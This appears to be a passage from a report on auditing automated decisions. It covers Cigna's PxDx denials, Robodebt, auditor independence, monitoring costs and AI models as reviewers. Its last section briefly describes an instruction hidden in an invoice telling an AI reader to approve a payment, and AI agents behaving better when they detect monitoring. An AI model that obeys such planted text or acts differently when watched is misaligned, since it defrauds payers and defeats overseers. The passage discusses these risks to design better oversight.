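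Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary refusal could cost a few hundred dollars to process, because a nurse and then a doctor had to look at it. It had cost Cigna less to pay a claim for a cheap test than to refuse it. Cigna's PxDx system lowered the cost of refusals. Former employees said doctors signed them in batches without opening patients' files, and one said a batch of 50 took ten seconds.

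ProPublica found 300,000 refusals in Cigna's records for two months of 2022. Reviewing them would have taken about 100 hours at 1.2 seconds each, but 50,000 hours at ten minutes each, which is two months of full-time work for about 150 doctors. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team created the system, said reviewing each refusal by hand would be an "administrative hassle" and mean hiring many more doctors.

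Cigna called ProPublica's story "riddled with factual errors". It said it used PxDx for only about 50 low-cost procedures, and only after patients had received them. According to Cigna, it paid 94% of these claims automatically, and the refusals made up less than 1% of all its claims. It also said that most patients owed nothing extra and that their doctors could appeal or resubmit the claim with another diagnosis code. *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'* (Becker's) adds that, according to the company, doctors review unmatched claims individually and receive no more than 50 at a time. In another statement, Cigna (2023) described PxDx as software that was neither AI nor an algorithm.

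Most of this is compatible with ProPublica's account, since an insurer can pay 94% of claims automatically and still refuse the other 6% without reading them. The two sides disagree about whether the doctors examined each refusal. Cigna's reply to the story doesn't mention the 1.2 seconds. In its answer to a class action, Cigna (2025) denied the paragraph of the complaint that contains the figure but gave no other figure.

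No court has yet decided whether the figure is right. According to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025), the judge let claims of unfair competition and breach of fiduciary duty go forward. But the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, found that PxDx had not been involved in the refusals that three of the six plaintiffs received. A Cigna medical officer had stated that every PxDx refusal produces its own letter and that no such letters existed for those three, and the plaintiffs had no evidence to contradict this. Outsiders often have to rely on a company's own records in this way to learn how it made a decision.

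The lawsuit over Cigna's automated denials is still open. According to *Joint Stipulation* (2026), filed by both sides, Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. Hoff (2026), in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*, reports that the plaintiffs asked the court on October 30 to approve a class of 3 million members.

Appeals are unlikely to make up for hasty reviews. ProPublica found a company document in which Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx refusal. If people appeal wrongful refusals at that rate, 95% of those errors never come to light through appeals. One patient appealed the refusal of a $350 vitamin D test. He lost his first appeal and won only when an outside doctor reviewed the case, seven months after the test.

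### A check tests only what someone specified

A company with enough careful reviewers can still miss a fault, because software flags only the departures that someone has programmed it to detect. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, is an expensive example. The government compared the fortnightly earnings reported by people on benefits with their yearly income in tax records. If the two didn't match and the person didn't explain the difference, the software spread the yearly figure evenly over the fortnights and calculated a debt.

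Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, lost the job, and truthfully reported no earnings for 13 fortnights on benefits. Averaged over the whole year, the A$26,000 income came to A$1,000 a fortnight, so the person seemed to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits. MiDAS in Michigan made the same averaging mistake with quarterly wages.

A continuous check that the software followed its rule would have passed these debts, because the tax figure and the division were both correct. But the law based benefits on what people earned in each fortnight, which an average can't show. In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that one such debt was invalid, and it stopped raising debts on averages alone. In a 2021 judgment approving a settlement, the court found that the government had unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people.

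Monitoring might have given an indirect warning. If many debts shrink or disappear once people send in their payslips, something is wrong with the calculation. But counting those debts wouldn't have shown that the rule was unlawful.

A periodic auditor with a wide remit can ask who approved the rule and on what authority, read the law, and compare a few finished cases with payslips. An auditor of Robodebt could also have asked for the legal advice. According to the royal commission that reported on the scheme in 2023, government lawyers had advised in 2014, before it began, that averaging income as the scheme did was not consistent with the law.

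An auditor with a wide remit can still miss the fault. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government departments, examined Robodebt in 2017. The Ombudsman recommended clearer letters and more help for the people affected, but accepted that the debts were accurate given the information the department had. The Ombudsman did not settle whether averaging was lawful. The royal commission later found that officials had misled the Ombudsman's office.

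Finding a fault doesn't always get it fixed. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal, the tribunal did not publish such rulings, and the scheme continued for more than two years. An auditor who reports to a legislature or publishes the findings has a better chance of making someone act.

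As in Michigan, once someone had identified the missing requirement, software could have enforced it by blocking any debt that lacked evidence of what the person earned in each fortnight.

### When auditors check their own work

Live checks need frequent adjustment, and auditors who make the adjustments later have to judge their own decisions. Suppose the payment company's internal auditor designs the check, decides that 18,818 alarms a day are too many, and raises the alarm threshold enough to halve them. If this lowers the share of errors caught from 90% to 70%, the company misses another 346 wrong decisions a day. At the end of the year, the same auditor must report whether the check is adequate.

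The Institute of Internal Auditors' standards presume that auditors' objectivity is impaired when they give assurance on an activity they were responsible for within the previous 12 months. An auditor who tunes a check every week is always within that period. American law is stricter for the external auditors of listed companies, who generally may not design or implement a client's financial information systems.

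Management also controls the data. If the payment company's engineers omit manually entered payments from the data feed, the auditor's software can't flag them. A participant in the NIST workshops asked how anyone could trust internal compliance monitoring given so many compliance failures.

One remedy is for the payment software to copy each record, as it is made, to storage that the company's engineers and managers can't alter. Internal audit or an outside firm could run this storage. Like a hash chain, it protects only the records that the software sends, so the auditor still has to compare them with outside sources.

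Another remedy is to treat the team that runs the check as monitors, whatever their job titles, and have a second auditor who had no part in designing or tuning the check examine their work. Gomez and colleagues discuss "co-sourcing", in which a permanent head of internal audit brings in outside specialists. They consider in-house and co-sourced teams less of a security risk than a fully outsourced audit, but more open to doubts about independence.

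The company can also divide the tasks so that auditors never run what they assess.

| Subject | What the monitoring team does | What the auditor does |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm limits | Sets and adjusts them | Examines the changes and recalculates their effect |
| Alarms | Investigates and closes them | Reviews a random sample of closed alarms |
| Data feed | Maintains it | Compares it with outside records |
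| The rule behind the decisions | Checks that the software follows it | Asks whether it is lawful and reasonable |

This division can slow repairs. An auditor who finds a bad alarm limit has to persuade the monitoring team to change it, and the software keeps missing errors in the meantime. Researchers also haven't settled where to draw the line between monitoring and auditing, and Rao and colleagues list the relationship between the two among the field's open questions.

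### What live checks cost to run

Published measurements of processing overhead are scarce, and AT&T's estimate of the extra network traffic from Gecko is about 25 years old. The NIST report contains many complaints about the cost of monitoring AI but no measurements. It also quotes a prediction that developers may have to accept a "monitorability tax", using slightly weaker models or spending more on computing to keep AI agents open to inspection.

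Log records from different computers can also arrive in the wrong order. Suppose the payment company's check raises an alarm for any payment that has no approval in the log. If 1% of approvals reach the log after their payments, the check raises 17,280 false alarms a day. The company can make the check wait for late records, but this also delays real alarms.

Checks also need maintenance. Participants in the NIST workshops said it was hard to keep up with vendors' rapid releases and to keep documentation current. Suppose the payment company has 200 checks and releases software every week, and each release has a 0.5% chance of disabling any given check. If nobody repairs them, about 46 of the 200 will have stopped working after a year. A disabled check raises no alarms, so after each release the company has to test every check with an error it should catch.

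Detailed logs expose people's private information, but removing the details makes the logs less useful to an auditor. Deleting names may not be enough, because the times and details of someone's activity can identify them. The NIST report cites a warning about this risk in incident reports on AI agents. It also notes that the law or a company's promises to its customers may forbid sharing logs with outsiders. One partial solution is to publish only summaries, as Anthropic does with Clio, a tool that finds patterns in how people use its models. But an auditor can't use a summary to check an individual decision.

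Staff with the right skills are hard to find. One workshop participant said an organisation with too few AI experts could develop blind spots and become overconfident, partly because nobody there can judge what to monitor. Another said organisations approve this kind of work slowly, and months pass before a field study can begin or a new employee can start.

Companies that rent a model face a further limit, because they can't examine its training data or internal workings. The NIST report cites an experiment in which several teams tried to discover a hidden objective in a model. Success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the team without that access failed. One team's failure is weak evidence, but most deployers also lack that access. Providers, in turn, often don't know what customers use their models for unless the customers report it. Some employees also use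 AI services through personal accounts, so their employer may not know there is anything to audit.

### AI as a reviewer

A language model could relieve the shortage of reviewers. If it takes five seconds per alarm, it can review 18,818 alarms in about 26 hours, so two copies running in parallel could handle the workload of 392 people. Participants in the NIST workshops asked how to combine such automated judges with human reviewers, but the report does not answer the question.

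How much a second model helps as a reviewer depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the system it reviews. Suppose the reviewer misses 80% of the system's errors because their causes mislead it too, and catches 90% of the rest. It then catches only 18% of all errors. If the company tested the reviewer only on planted errors without those shared causes, it would measure a catch rate of 90%.

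Using a model from another provider to audit decisions may help less than hoped. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each question had three wrong answers, chance alone would produce a match about 33% of the time. Models from the same provider tended to make more similar mistakes, but the errors of larger and more accurate models were highly correlated even across providers.

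Reviewing models also make mistakes that a clerk would not. For example, a thief could hide an instruction in an invoice telling any AI that reads it to approve the payment. If the system under review is an AI agent, it may behave better when it detects monitoring. Rao and colleagues list this danger under security.

A company can reduce the overlap by giving the reviewing model different evidence, such as the supplier's original file instead of the converted date. People can also recheck a small random sample of the dismissed alarms. In the example, if the model dismisses 90% of the false alarms and 82% of the real errors, about 7.6% of the dismissed alarms are real errors. A person who rechecks 60 dismissed alarms a day against the original files has a 99% chance of finding at least one real error, and the work takes ten hours. A person who checks only the converted dates will probably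 find none.
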